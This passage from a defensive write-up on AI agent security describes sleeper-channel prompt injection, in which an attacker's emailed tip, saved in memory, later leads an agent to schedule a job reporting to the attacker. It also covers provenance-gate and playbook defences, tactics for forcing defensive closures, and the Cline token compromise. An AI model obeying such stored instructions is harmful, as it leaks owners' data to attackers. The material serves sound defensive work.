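*Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) studies personal agents that run continuously, including OpenClaw, the program the altered Cline release installed. It defines a sleeper channel as an attack in which untrusted content enters by one route, stays in storage, and later takes effect by another route without further action by the attacker. The content may be stored in the agent's memory, a file, a scheduled job, or a skill, which is a set of instructions the agent can save for reuse.

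In the paper's main example, an attacker emails the agent's owner a tip about running a daily health check on the computer. The tip says to send the results to a web address, and the agent saves a summary of the tip. Days later, the owner asks the agent to set up the health check described in that email. The agent creates a scheduled job that reports to the attacker's address. The software permits this because the request came from the owner.

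If the owner blocks the attacker's emails after the agent has saved the summary, the summary remains. Once the agent has created the job, clearing the agent's memory doesn't stop it, because the scheduler runs the job independently of the agent. The owner has to find and delete the job.

Maloyan and Namiot tested the middle step on one unnamed model. They gave it the saved note, OpenClaw's standard warning about outside content and the owner's request. Despite the warning, the model produced a valid job with the attacker's address in 19 of 20 trials. In a two-stage version, it did so in 7 of 10. Because the owner had asked for this health check and the note gave only one address, the test is close to outcome manipulation. It gives little evidence of how often a model would obey a stored instruction unrelated to the owner's request.

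Their proposed defence keeps track of where everything came from. When content arrives, the software tags it with its channel, its sender and the sender's device. If the agent later makes something new from stored items *b*₁ to *b*ₙ, the result inherits all their sources:

Π(*f*(*b*₁, …, *b*ₙ)) = ⋃ᵢ (τ(*b*ᵢ) ∪ Π(*b*ᵢ))

τ(*b*) is the set of tags an item received when it arrived, and Π(*b*) is the set of all sources that contributed to it. A summary of the attacker's email therefore keeps the attacker's tag, however the agent rewords it.

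Before the agent takes a consequential action *α*, such as sending a message or scheduling a job, a gate outside the model collects the sources behind it. The gate recognises only a fixed list of actions and refuses any whose sources are incomplete. It permits the rest if

Π(*α*) ⊆ *T*, or the owner has approved exactly this action

where *T* is the set of sources the owner trusts. The owner approves on a separate device that the model can't operate. Each approval works once, expires after a set time, and covers only the exact action shown. In the example, the gate would stop the job and name the email's sender as an untrusted source.

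Maloyan and Namiot prove that every action the gate permits satisfies this condition, given seven assumptions about the software. The most demanding assumption is that the software observes every read and write of anything that could influence the model. Their prototype covers five of the ten necessary checkpoints, all of them around scheduled jobs. Nobody has deployed the full defence, and Maloyan and Namiot have so far only registered a plan to measure how well it works.

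The gate would suit a personal assistant better than an issue sorter. It counts everything in the model's context as a source, so once the sorter had read a stranger's issue, a maintainer would have to approve every label and comment. The tags would still help in an incident, because an operator could use them to find everything an agent had saved from one sender. If the operator also withdrew trust from that sender, the gate would block later actions based on what the agent had already stored.

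### Playbooks for memory and retrieval indexes

The Coalition for Secure AI's framework includes playbooks for two kinds of stored content. The first covers an agent's memory. A program checks newly saved items for signs of tampering, such as duplicates or unusual chains of reasoning. When it flags an item, the team suspends access to the affected part of the memory and isolates the session from users. Analysts compare the item with earlier, harmless ones, then delete or relabel it. They reset the agent if the attack has affected how it plans.

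The second playbook covers false tags on items in a retrieval index, which can make the software retrieve the wrong items. The team temporarily removes a suspicious item from the index, a person reviews its tags, and the team rebuilds the index from the items that pass. A third playbook combines the first two for attacks that respond to a hidden trigger. The team isolates suspicious records, inspects them by hand, purges the bad ones and updates the index.

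Rebuilding is the strongest of these steps because it also removes entries nobody noticed, as long as the source material is clean. Relabelling is the weakest because a relabelled record can still reach the model. In Maloyan and Namiot's test, the model usually used the attacker's address despite a warning.

All three playbooks proceed only if a monitor flags something odd. The memory monitor checks new items, so it could miss an instruction saved before the monitor was switched on. An operator who has just closed a channel has better information than the monitor, because they know the channel's name and roughly when the first hostile item arrived. They can review everything the agent has saved from that channel since then, whether or not it looks suspicious.

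### What closing a channel costs

While the issue channel is closed, the issue sorter does no work. At 40 issues an hour, a one-day pause leaves 960 unsorted. If the maintainers have closed only the agent's access, they can still read the issues themselves, but probably not all of them.

Some of those issues may be urgent. A user who finds an unexpected program after an update may be the first to notice that an attacker has published an altered release, and may report it as an ordinary issue. Missing a report can give an attacker time to act. Cline did not answer Khan's private warning for 39 days, and the evidence suggests that the theft happened in that time.

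If a scanner closes a channel automatically, an attacker can also trigger the closure on purpose. If the maintainers paused the sorter for a day after each detection, a stranger could keep it switched off by posting one recognisable injection a day. The harm could be more serious if the agent helps with security. An intruder could plant an obvious injection in a firewall log so that the operator stops the agent that sorts alerts, then carry on with less chance of being discovered.

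The usual reply is to keep closures narrow and easy to reverse. If the maintainers quarantine only the hostile issue, they lose access to one issue and honest reporters notice nothing. Software can quarantine a single issue automatically, while a person decides on any broader closure. If a restricted sorter is ready as a fallback, some sorting can continue even during a broad closure.

Platforms can make narrow closures easier. In June 2026, GitHub introduced policies that control who can start workflows and which events can start them, for one repository or a whole organisation. An operator can use such a policy to stop strangers from starting an agent while leaving the issue tracker open to them. GitHub's change to the cache is also narrow, because the affected workflows can still read the shared cache, and a run that tries to save to it continues with a warning. A small number of workflows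 lost the benefit of caching, and their operators need a separate, trusted workflow to fill the cache.

This reply holds against an attacker who posts a few hostile items. It holds less well when an attacker posts hundreds from new accounts, or when nobody knows which item was hostile. In those cases, a broad closure may be justified. Even a narrow closure can require a broad clean-up, because maintainers who quarantine one issue still have to revoke every credential an attacker could have reached through it.

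### When to reopen a channel

Before maintainers reopen a channel, they should have replaced the exposed credentials, dealt with stored content, reviewed the affected runs and retested the agent.

The list of credentials has to include any that an attacker could reach indirectly through the agent, such as Cline's publishing tokens. The maintainers should then try each old credential and confirm that the service refuses it. Cline went further and replaced its long-lived npm tokens with trusted publishing, and each version now carries a signed record of the source code and the run that produced it. TanStack's malicious packages also carried valid records, because the attackers had got inside the build. Cline's other change, removing caches from every workflow that handles publishing credentials, is therefore just as important.

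How to treat stored content depends on how much its loss would matter. Deleting a build cache only makes the next run slower, so there is little reason to inspect it first. An agent's memory may hold months of useful notes, so the maintainers can instead restore a copy from before the first hostile item, or have a person read everything saved since. They should also check guidance files, saved skills and scheduled jobs. The Coalition for Secure AI says the evidence to copy before containment includes the state of any retrieval index.

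The review of runs should cover the whole period in which the attacker could have acted. Cline's first audit stopped at 9 February, when the company closed the channel, but the token worked until 17 February. Its second audit covered the full period. Cline compared every npm package with the source code file by file, and traced every extension release to an authorised run. It also checked a plugin whose credentials had never been exposed.

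Comparing the files was important because the account name on a release is weak evidence that the release is legitimate. Anyone who steals the token can publish under the same name. Cline's first audit noted that authorised accounts had published all the npm versions, and StepSecurity found that version 2.3.0 came from a Cline account. The warning signs were that someone had published it manually and without the signed record that normally came with Cline's releases.

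The Coalition for Secure AI lists trying to reproduce the attack among its checks before recovery. The maintainers can do this in a private copy of the repository with fake credentials. They should first run the original hostile issue against the old workflow, because if the attack fails there, the test may not be working. Then they can run it against the repaired workflow.

If the agent refuses an injected instruction in all ten test runs, the attack's true success rate could still be as high as 26% (95% confidence limit, assuming independent runs). After 50 refusals the limit is about 6%, and after 300 it is about 1%. These figures apply only to the exact text tested, and an attacker can write a different one. The maintainers should therefore also give the agent the hostile instruction as its operator, so that it is more likely to comply. If it still can't reach a credential or send one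 out, the repair doesn't depend on the model's refusal.

They should also test different instructions separately. When Gadgil and colleagues combined attacks, Opus 4.7 installed the vulnerable library in seven of ten trials if that instruction came first, but in none if the agent had already encountered the instruction about the private key. The obvious attack may have made the agent more suspicious of the subtle one. Mixing the two in one test could make the agent seem safer than it is.

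The Coalition also recommends restoring service in stages, with closer monitoring than usual. The issue sorter could start with issues from project members, then take new issues from strangers, and finally work through the backlog, which may contain more hostile text. Some projects won't be able to meet all these conditions, for instance because their agent needs a powerful token to do its job. Cline permanently removed its issue-sorting agent instead of reopening the channel, and decided that any future automation would have read-only access and no shell.
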